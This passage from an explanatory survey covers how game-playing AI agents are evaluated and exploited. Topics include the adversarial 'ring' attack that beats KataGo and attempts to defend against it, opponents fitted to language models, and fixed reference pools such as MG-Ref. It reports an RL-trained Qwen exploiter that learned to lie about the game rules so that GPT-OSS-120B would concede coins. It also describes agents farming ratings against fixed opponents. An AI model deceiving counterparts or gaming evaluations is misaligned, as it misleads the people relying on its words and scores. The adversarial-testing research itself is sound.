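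More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The exploiter won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the second exploiter took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowered this to 10%. The exploiter trained on about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

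### A ring of stones

The exploiter wins without playing Go well. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the exploiter started to build a small group that a strong player would consider dead, meaning that it can't avoid capture. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the exploiter slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere instead, and lost the game because the ring was captured.

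In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows several of these games.

Wu suggested that the network, which passes information along a group from stone to stone, may not detect when it has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing one stone to break a ring could dramatically alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the change had almost no effect on the real state of the game. This links the error to the ring shape but doesn't prove that the network counts liberties more than once.

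People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, an online Go server. The bot ran a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the same attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

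The exploiter did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Though these wins are remarkable for such a weak player, an arena would have recorded scores of 94% and 96% for the two programs, and a reader might have thought them safe. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same idea. An opponent trained against one agent can therefore be a poor test of another, even when both have the same weakness.

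### The exploiter as one entrant among many

Wang and colleagues let the public play their exploiter on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a member of the team who was new to Go also beat it. The results form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and even amateurs beat the exploiter. This cycle spans almost the whole range of skill, although the spinning-top theory predicts few cycles among very strong players.

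How far would KataGo's rating have fallen if the exploiter had entered a tournament? Suppose 100 programs play a round-robin: KataGo, the exploiter and 98 others that are all equally strong. The exploiter wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo and loses every other game. Fitting Elo ratings as before gives these results:

| KataGo's win rate against each of the 98 | Elo lead over them without the exploiter | Elo lead with the exploiter | KataGo's average score with the exploiter |
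|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 63 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 382 | 363 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 798 | 677 | 0.98 |

KataGo stays first in every row, and the exploiter finishes last, about 800 points below the 98. KataGo's rating drops most in the bottom row because at such high win rates a small change in results corresponds to many Elo points. In the middle row, KataGo's average score falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, while its worst matchup falls from 0.90 to 0.03. Pushing KataGo out of first place would take 41 copies of the exploiter.

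An online ladder that pairs players of similar strength might not have shown even this much. It would match the exploiter, a 17-kyu player, mostly with other beginners and hardly ever with KataGo.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the exploiter could not win any of 400 games against a new network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

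In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence by training new exploiters against each defended program. The first was Wu's, which KataGo had continued to use. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest exploiter and the exploiter then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks used in KataGo and the other programs that people had beaten.

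| Program under attack | Visits per move | New exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions in training | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
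| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The shares include the training of any earlier exploiter that the new one started from. The last is so high because the transformer had a short training run, and it played at about the level of top humans.)

The exploiter in the second row reached 91% with a new trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. All the other exploiters in the table used rings, varying the size of the ring and the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, likewise described the attack in the sixth row and the one on the transformer as the same ring attack.

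In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new exploiters to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, one exploiter's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues could still beat KataGo by training an older exploiter further, with less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. That exploiter won 75% of games. A retest with only the two new exploiters would have made KataGo look repaired.

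The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits, the last exploiter won less often than the original had against the unprotected network, despite much more training. But the defended program lost 66% of ordinary games to the unprotected KataGo, a gap of about 115 Elo points. A ladder without exploiters would therefore rank the defended program lower, even though it is harder to exploit.

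Tseng and colleagues think that defending a Go program against enough known attacks might eventually protect it completely, because defending against any single one takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks was the bottleneck and took 18 times as much compute as the defence. Their paper, last revised in January 2025, doesn't cover the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024.

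*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the Go exploiters with MADRID, a faster method for finding weaknesses. MADRID searches for situations that an agent handles badly instead of training an opponent. But such a situation matters in a real game only if an opponent can bring it about.

### Was the rating right for its purpose?

One could reply that KataGo's rating was correct, because it described how KataGo did against ordinary opponents, which is what most users wanted to know. Wang and colleagues say that ring-shaped groups are very uncommon in normal play. People had used KataGo for years as a training partner and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before.

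KataGo's weakness should rarely affect its analysis of ordinary games, because players in those games don't try to build rings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) still uses KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point of the board.

The rarity of rings is a much weaker defence of the rating as a guide to whether anyone can beat KataGo. Rings are rare because ordinary opponents have no reason to make them. The team examined ten games that the finished exploiter lost, and in every one it had still made a ring or come within one stone of completing one. A position's rarity in past games therefore doesn't protect a program from an opponent who wants to reach it.

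Pelrine beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, although the estimate of 4500 might lead people to think that no human could. Finding the attack required a copy of the network and at least thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which is a real obstacle, but once the games were public, other people could copy the attack for free.

### What carries over to language agents

A program can be very strong on average and still have a simple, fatal weakness. Go should have been a favourable case for KataGo because the rules are fixed, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and self-play constantly rewards a program for finding its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a separate team also trained an exploiter against a copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program, and won 65% of games at 800 visits.

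People learned the attack from games against a program they could download, then used it on programs whose networks were private, such as FineArt. Someone could similarly look for weaknesses in an open language model and try to exploit them in a commercial one, though the Go results don't show how often this would work.

The ring itself probably doesn't carry over to language models. It is a flaw in how one family of Go programs, trained almost entirely through self-play, reads the board. Language models learn mainly from text and play many games, so their weaknesses are probably different and may vary from game to game.

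KataGo's network also didn't change during the attack and kept no memory of earlier games, so the same trap kept working. A language agent that can read the record of its previous games might notice a repeated trap, and its developer might replace the model before an exploiter has finished training. Agents that are frozen for an arena's final are closer to KataGo's situation.

Cost is probably the biggest difference between exploiting KataGo and exploiting a language model. The Go exploiter played about a million games, and its search queried KataGo's network around 300 times for each of its own moves. At the seven cents per poker hand given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, even a million hands would cost $70,000, without any such search. An exploiter for a language model has to learn from far fewer games or from a cheaper stand-in for the model.

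Researchers who train language models to play Go still tend to judge their results by average strength. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) supports its Go benchmark by showing that scores on it correlate at 0.92 with Elo ratings from games among several models. This is good evidence that the two measure much the same thing, but a high score on both doesn't rule out exploitability. The 2022 KataGo would have done well on both, even though it lost to an opponent trained against it.

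## Language models against opponents fitted to them

Nobody has trained an opponent against a language model for a million games, as researchers did with KataGo, but other studies have used methods that need less computation. One trained a small language model against a larger one. Another used models' recorded choices to calculate how much an opponent could have earned. A third trained exploiters against a reinforcement-learning agent that had also played language models.

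### A lie about scissors

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors and can't see the other's hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins simultaneously. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

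Two honest players average 50 points a round each if they always give the coins to whoever values them more. Two greedy players who always claim everything average 27.5, since each gets five coins and holds the winning hand half the time. A player can secure this 27.5 average against anyone, because claiming all ten coins always gets it at least five. The game isn't zero-sum, so exploitability doesn't have its strict meaning here. But a player who averages less than 27.5 would have done better by always claiming everything.

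Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an exploiter, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to maximise its own points against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that stayed fixed at its low reasoning setting. They ran the training three times, and each run took about 56 hours on a single H100. The exploiter did badly at first but overtook GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps, or only about 3,200 games if each step used one batch of 64. From then on, its reward rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The paper shows this as curves averaged over the three runs, which are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

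The exploiter sometimes won by lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In one such exchange, it worked through the arithmetic without considering that the other player might be lying. A higher reasoning setting might catch the lie, but the experiment did not test one.

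A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, gave a similar result after about 150 steps. The model is available only through OpenAI's paid API, and the run cost about $300 in fees. Building an exploiter against a commercial model can therefore be affordable, at least in a short game where the model has such a simple weakness.

The Trust-and-Split result doesn't show that a well-rated agent had a hidden weakness. An apparent baseline running GPT-OSS-120B already had a poor rating at MindGames, and that rating was for a different game.

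Piche and colleagues then attacked agents they had trained with Advantage Alignment. This method changes ordinary reinforcement learning so that an agent tends to help its opponent after doing well and to hurt its opponent after doing badly. The resulting agents play roughly tit-for-tat. Over eight runs, new exploiters gained no advantage against them and learned to cooperate instead.

This is good evidence that the method helps, but the search used only one kind of exploiter. Each run took about 12 hours, compared with 56 hours against GPT-OSS-120B, although a larger opponent also takes longer to reply. Separately trained greedy agents did slightly better than the Advantage Alignment agents when the two played each other, earning 30.0 points a round to their 26.2. The Advantage Alignment agents could have secured 27.5, a little more than they earned. Two of the eight training runs also produced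 greedy agents. These agents are hard to exploit, but they give up most of the points they could earn by cooperating.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, fitted opponents to six language models without training anything. The game has two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same time. These are their prizes, with Row's first, as multiples of a base prize:

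| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. When Row plays Top half the time, Column earns 1.5 on average whatever it does. If Row always plays Top, Column can earn 2 by always playing Right, which is 33% more.

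Foster asked for each choice in a new conversation and described the opponent only as "another participant". Each situation had 12 versions, which differed in the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. For every version and base prize, Foster collected 40 replies from each of three open models and 10 from each of three commercial ones.

With reasoning switched on and k at 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their replies as Row. In some replies, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly and then picked one action anyway. With k at 2, the models playing Row nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so Top's overall share was close to 50% and the models appeared to mix perfectly. But an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted almost every choice.

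To measure what such an opponent could earn, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to choose the opponent's best action and the other to calculate how much that action earned. Using the same replies for both would have counted luck as a gain. Suppose a Row player chooses between two actions with equal probability and gives ten replies. The more common action turns up 6.2 times on average, so an opponent chosen and scored on those ten replies would seem to gain 8%. With separate halves, the expected gain is zero. Against the commercial models, however, the opponent chose its action from only five replies per prompt, so it must sometimes have chosen the wrong one and earned less than it would have with more replies to go on.

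Three of the six models also appear in Game Arena's ranking for November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arena now covers 39 models and ten games, and combines results from the games into one Bradley–Terry rating, with equal weight for each game. The table shows these ratings beside the opponent's gains, as percentages of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the last column, the models could choose to call a tool that returned a random number.

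| Model | Game Arena rating | Opponent's gain, no randomizer | Opponent's gain, randomizer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 (7th) | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 (30th) | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 (39th) | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | none | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
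| Gemma 4 31B | none | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | none | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |

Without the randomizer, the highest-rated of the three commercial models was also the least exploited. When the models had the randomizer, the fitted opponent clearly gained only against Gemini, although Gemini's interval overlaps those of the other two. Haiku used the randomizer in nearly every decision, while Gemini used it in 38% of decisions when k was 8. Gemini's lead of 147 rating points predicts that it would beat Haiku in about 70% of games, but the lead is weak evidence of which model is easier to exploit at matching pennies.

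Three models are too few to show whether ratings and exploitability are correlated, and matching pennies isn't one of the arena's ten games. The arena's new schedule also makes a bad matchup harder to find. To save money, it includes fewer games between two models once a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them with high confidence. Pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16% of the maximum number of games, compared with 96% for pairs within 40 points. If a low-rated model were good at beating one strong rival, the fit could not represent this, and the pair would play few games.

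### How much weight the gains can bear

An opponent's gain depends on which mistake a model makes. When k was 4 or 8, Gemini without the randomizer always played Right as Column. At k = 8, an opponent who knows this earns 2 instead of the 1.875 from equilibrium play, a gain of 7%. Against a model that always played Left, the same opponent would earn 8, a gain of 327%. As Column, Nemotron nearly always chose the action listed first, so it played Left in about half of the prompts. By a rough calculation from its choices, this mistake accounts for more than half of the 56% gain against it.

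Even so, a Column player who makes this mistake loses much less than its opponent gains, earning 1 base prize instead of 1.5. The prizes always add up to the same total only when k is 2, and in that case one side's gain equals the other's loss.

The fitted opponent also has the unusual advantage of knowing the exact wording of the model's prompt. By a rough estimate from Foster's published shares, an opponent who knew only the prizes and the model's role would gain little when k is 2, and its average gain would range from about 11% against Gemini to 38% against Nemotron. So someone who had never seen the prompt could still exploit much of the weakness.

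Foster states that these analyses were "defined after reading replies". Someone who chooses a measure after seeing the data can pick one that happens to give a striking result, and the intervals don't account for that. This matters little for the gains without a randomizer, which are large and follow almost directly from how often the models chose each action. It matters more for the small gains in the last column, where another reasonable measure might have moved a borderline result across zero.

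Haiku and Luna may still be exploitable, even though their intervals include zero. Foster estimates that an opponent who knew their exact probabilities could gain from zero to 14% against Haiku and from zero to 19% against Luna. None of these opponents played a live match, and a model that could see its past results might change its behaviour.

Seeing its own past choices doesn't necessarily make a model less predictable. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster asked the models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six brought their share of each letter close to 50%. But they did it by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who knew the last letter could usually guess the next.

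### Solly, measured as it learned

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary opponents with a fitted one more directly, in Liar's Poker, although the agent it tested was not a language model. The agent, Solly, is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning in games against itself.

In the smallest version, each player holds three digits from 1 to 3. On each turn, a player either bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", or challenges the last bid. A bidder whom everyone challenges may raise the bid once. When the bidding ends, the last bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each opponent one unit otherwise.

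These are Solly's two-player results, with standard errors:

| Opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Opponent trained against Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

In an arena with only the two language models, Solly would come first, with an average score of 0.575 and a worst matchup of 0.55. Solly scored only 0.44 against the trained opponent, so the coverage gap is about 0.11. If the game favours neither player, Solly's exploitability is at least about 0.06. The human players nearly revealed this weakness, but 100 hands are too few to tell 48% from 55%.

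Dewey and colleagues also tracked Solly's exploitability over time in a three-player version of the game. They froze Solly at successive points in its training and trained new opponents for a million steps against two copies of each frozen version. The opponents used deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible move. Three equally good players would break even on average, and a player who won every round with a correct bid would earn 2 units a round. The opponents earned about 1 unit a round against a Solly trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against the most experienced versions.

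Such a series is informative only if the exploiters are comparable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the same algorithm with the same settings against every agent, which Dewey and colleagues did. Their figures are still lower bounds, and the true decline may have been smaller if Solly's later weaknesses were harder for this method to find. Exploiters with layers four times as large earned no more, so network size probably wasn't the limit. But the retests of KataGo showed that a different exploiter can succeed where the usual ones fail.

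Language models released later also lost to Solly when they played without help. Dewey and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3 bid according to the probabilities and generally played as if nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used its option to raise a challenged bid. The researchers think people who can adapt would easily beat such models in a game with several players, but did not test this.

When the researchers gave language models Solly's recommended probabilities for each decision, most of the models improved and some beat Solly. The researchers credit the models' own reasoning, since simply following the advice should have led to an even match. Seeing Solly's strategy may also have helped the models anticipate its play, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

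### Ratings and exploitability in the same study

Nobody appears to have published both a rating and an exploitability figure for the same language agents. A few papers from 2026 come close.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on a board game. Its Elo rating rose from 1287 to 1525, and 77% of the trained model's moves in completed games were optimal. The untrained model had forfeited 121 of its 160 games, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to make legal moves. The share of optimal moves is closer to a measure of exploitability than a rating is, because it doesn't depend on how well the opponents play. But a model that plays three out of four moves optimally can still lose every game to an opponent who steers it into positions where it makes mistakes.

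*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports no ratings, but it tests language models in a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how another agent learns. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider. The version with 3 billion parameters lost less, scoring −4.9 and −11.1. Larger models usually do better on general tests, but these results suggest that they may not be harder to exploit. However, the opponent was not fitted to either model, and a different opponent might have reversed the order.

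The closest any study comes to reporting both ratings and exploitability for language models is a test of programs that a language model wrote. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise the code of game-playing programs, which then played without it. They rated the programs against 15 established search methods in more than 400 games, and the new programs had the highest average rating in each of four groups of games. They also measured exploitability in three games small enough to compute an exact best response: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice.

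Li and colleagues had selected the code for its results against a series of opponents, not for low exploitability, but the new search method still lowered exploitability in all three games. However, adding one component, which estimates the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its earlier moves, raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. Such estimates may help against an opponent who plays as expected, but an opponent who knows about them can choose moves that make them wrong.

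## Choosing the opponents: from repeated rock-paper-scissors to fixed reference pools

In an arena, agents usually play whichever opponents happen to enter. To measure how exploitable the agents are, evaluators can choose the opponents instead, and a few projects have tried this. The most thorough of them used a very simple game.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

In the early 2000s, Darse Billings ran two programming competitions in rock-paper-scissors. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, and each program could see all earlier moves in the match. A program that moves at random breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a program has to predict its opponent, and any rule it uses for this can make its own moves predictable. Billings told entrants that the field would include some weak programs.

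*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 of these programs into a fixed test for learning agents. Eighteen are simple "seed" bots. One always plays rock, one follows the digits of pi, and one plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Competitors wrote the other 25. Iocainebot, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways and derives six strategies from each prediction, some of which allow for an opponent who is also predicting iocainebot. It then plays the strategy that has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds more predictors to the same design.

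A player gains a point for each round it wins and loses one for each round it loses, so match scores run from −1,000 to 1,000 and the value of the game is zero. Lanctot and colleagues calculate each player's average score against the 43 bots and what they call its within-population exploitability, which is the highest score any single bot gets against it. They subtract the second figure from the first to get an aggregate score.

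| Bot | Average score | Heaviest loss to any bot | Aggregate score | Rank by average | Rank by aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Iocainebot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Halbot | 212.4 | 176.2 | 36.2 | 4 | 15 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 | 8 | 29 |
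| Shofar | 152.0 | 16.9 | 135.1 | 11 | 5 |
| Randbot (random moves) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 27 | 17 |

The top two bots keep their places, but the order below them changes a lot. Russrocker4 falls from 8th to 29th because one bot beats it by 530 points a match. Randbot, which can't be exploited, rises ten places and finishes ahead of 26 bots designed to win.

The aggregate score gives equal weight to an agent's average result and its heaviest loss. An agent that loses 100 more points to its worst opponent can therefore make up for it by winning 100 more on average, which is fairly easy against weak bots. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that other weights may suit other purposes. One advantage of the heaviest loss is that adding copies of a bot can't change it, whereas each copy of a weak bot raises the average of the agents that beat it.

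To see how much the pool missed, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight opponents against each bot, using two reinforcement-learning methods with memories of 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds. The best of the eight won 420 points a match on average, while the most damaging opponent already in the pool won 316, or 75% as much. The average coverage gap was therefore at least 104 points. Lanctot and colleagues thought this close enough to rely on the pool from then on, since training opponents took much more computation.

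Five very weak bots make the pool look better at revealing exploitability than it is. Each loses nearly every round to some other bot in the pool, so a trained opponent can do almost no better against it. If the trained opponents also won nearly every round against those five, the pool revealed only about 66% of the exploitability that training revealed in the other 38.

### A language model among the bots

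Lanctot and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a family of language models, without training it on the game. Before each round, the model reads the moves so far and a one-line description of the game, then predicts the opponent's next move. The agent plays the move that beats the predicted one.

| Model size (parameters) | Average score | Heaviest loss to any bot | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
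| 400 million | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| 1 billion | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| 70 billion | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

Increasing the model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score by only 2 points but cut the heaviest loss by almost three quarters. Either model would rank sixth among the bots by average score, but the larger one would rank fourth by aggregate score and the smaller one sixteenth. The larger model lost much less to the strongest bots, but it also won 411 fewer points from one bot, Inocencio, and such changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

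Even so, the figure of 45.8 is far below the agent's true exploitability. The agent always plays the move that beats its single most likely prediction, so its moves involve no chance. None of the 43 bots had a copy of the model, but an opponent with a copy and the prompt could work out every move beforehand and win all 1,000 rounds. The agent's exploitability is therefore 1,000, the maximum, and the coverage gap is about 954 points.

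Chinchilla was never public, but the same weakness may exist in models that anyone can download. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the agent to Google's open Gemma 3 models. The largest, a 27-billion-parameter model, averaged 193 points, and its worst loss was 67 points. If it chooses its moves the same way Chinchilla did, it is just as exploitable.

An opponent of this kind is easy to build. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tests language models at rock-paper-scissors against a program that reads the model's probability for each possible next move. If rock has a 90% probability, the program plays paper. Models tuned to follow instructions did worse against it than untuned ones, apparently because they favoured a single move more strongly.

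Another limitation of a published pool is that entrants can train on it. Lanctot and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent against all 43 bots, and it averaged 220 points against them. When they trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other 10, it averaged only 120 to 130 points over 50 such splits. Completely new opponents might have been harder still, because bots from the same competitions share habits. A neural network trained to predict 30 of the bots also correctly predicted 56% of the moves in games between bots it had never seen, compared with 33% by chance.

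### MG-Ref

The MindGames organisers have released a fixed pool of language agents, the MindGames Reference Set (MG-Ref), so that developers can test a new agent without a live server. For Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, it contains the agents of the three highest-placed Efficient teams: In2AI, STARS and RLGaming. For Secret Mafia, it contains four agents, from RLGaming, Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus. The organisers wanted agents with high ratings that made few errors, because forfeits had decided so many games in the competition. The In2AI, STARS and RLGaming agents caused no forfeits in 1,061 games of Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma.

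A new agent plays 198 games on a balanced schedule. In Blotto, it plays each of the three opponents ten times, five from each seat. In Codenames, it takes each of the four roles equally often, and the reference agents take turns as its teammate. This schedule prevents a record like Corleone's, which included at least 71 games against an opponent that could hardly make a legal move.

The reference agents keep their final ratings from the competition, and only the newcomer's rating changes. Developers who test their agents a year apart can therefore compare results, because their agents face the same opponents with the same ratings. On a live ladder, the same rating can mean something different a year later.

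The selection doesn't remove every forfeit, however, since STARS's agent gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 Codenames games. It also uses each team's overall placing, which can hide how an agent does in a particular game. RLGaming's agent is one of the three opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, although it lost nearly all its games there. Corleone's agent had the second-highest rating in that game and won 47% of the time, but MG-Ref leaves it out because it placed fourth overall.

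The opponents may also be too similar. The three chosen agents gave similar replies in Blotto, and if they also play alike, playing all three reveals little more than playing one. Suppose all three always sent 7, 7 and 6 units to the three fields. A new agent that always sent 8, 8 and 4 would win all 30 games and get a high rating, even though an opponent sending 10, 5 and 5 would beat it every time.

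MG-Ref contains no exploiter and is unlikely ever to include one, because its selection rule favors highly rated agents. The opponent that beat KataGo ranked as a novice in ordinary play, so such a rule would have excluded it.

According to *MINDGAMES*, the fixed ratings in MG-Ref reproduce the competition's remedy for rating farming. But the agents in the first stage farmed ratings against opponents that never changed, and MG-Ref's opponents never change either. These opponents are stronger than the old baselines, and the official test has a fixed number of games, but developers can practise against them beforehand for as long as they like. The rock-paper-scissors results suggest how much that practice could inflate a score.

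### Growing a pool by search

The members of both pools were originally competition entries. The double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, instead creates opponents for the pool as it goes. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) sets out the loop, which for a symmetrical game such as Blotto has four steps:

1. Find the best mixture of the strategies now in the pool, meaning a way of choosing among them at random that no member can beat on average.
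2. Search all the strategies that the rules allow for a best response to that mixture.
3. Add the response to the pool.
4. Repeat until no response scores above the value of the game.

The table shows how the loop runs for a single round of Blotto, starting from one allocation. Where several responses are equally good, it shows one of them.

| Newest member of the pool | Best mixture of the whole pool | Response |
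|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 6) | (7, 7, 6) every time | (8, 8, 4) |
| (8, 8, 4) | (8, 8, 4) every time | (10, 5, 5) |
| (10, 5, 5) | the three so far, one third each | (4, 9, 7) |
| (4, 9, 7) | (4, 9, 7) every time | (5, 10, 5) |
| (5, 10, 5) | (7, 7, 6), (4, 9, 7) and (5, 10, 5), one third each | (8, 11, 1) |

The mixture in the third row is agent M from the earlier Blotto example, which breaks even with every opponent in its pool but always loses to (4, 9, 7). In the last row, (8, 8, 4) and (10, 5, 5) are no longer in the mixture, but they stay in the pool in case a later mixture uses them.

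Every response in the table wins every game against the mixture it answers. After four additions, nothing in the pool can beat the best mixture, yet it is still as exploitable as the single allocation that began the process. So in this game, being unbeaten in a pool of five well-chosen opponents is very weak evidence that a strategy is hard to exploit.

The loop must eventually stop, because each repetition adds a new way to divide all 20 units and there are only 231. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) states that once the search finds nothing new, the best mixture of the pool is also optimal in the full game. The loop often stops with a pool much smaller than the full list of strategies, but in the worst case it adds them all.

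In larger games, researchers train approximate responses instead. This version goes by the name of policy-space response oracles, or PSRO.

Hennes and colleagues show how much the search matters. They ran the loop for 20 repetitions on the 1,000-round version of rock-paper-scissors, then tested the final mixture against the 43 bots. When they trained the responses by reinforcement learning, the mixture's largest loss to any bot was 423 points a match. When they instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each response as a short program and used an evolutionary search to improve the programs, the largest loss fell to about 25 points, give or take 20.

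In another of their comparisons, a slightly higher average came with a much larger worst loss. When the language model wrote each program in one attempt from a description of the opponents in the current mixture, the result averaged 130 points against the 43 bots, and its heaviest loss was 67. When the model had no information about those opponents, the average was 135, but the heaviest loss was 614.

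The double-oracle loop also depends on keeping old opponents. Li and colleagues, whose language model wrote game-playing programs, froze each champion and made it the sole opponent for the next stage. They rightly note that a fixed opponent invites overfitting to its flaws. But in a game with cycles, replacing the opponent with each new champion need not force the search towards more robust play, as they argue it does. In Blotto, a search that has to beat only the latest champion can go from (7, 7, 6) to (8, 8, 4) to (10, 5, 5) and back again forever. The double-oracle loop avoids this cycle because its mixture includes all three.

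AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, made exploiters well known as training partners. It reached grandmaster level in 2019. Its developers trained a league of agents in which main exploiters practised against the current main agents, while league exploiters practised against the entire league to find weaknesses that many members shared. The main agents then had to learn to beat the exploiters. Lanctot and colleagues nevertheless count StarCraft among the games in which people found ways to beat such programs consistently.

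### Which opponents to include

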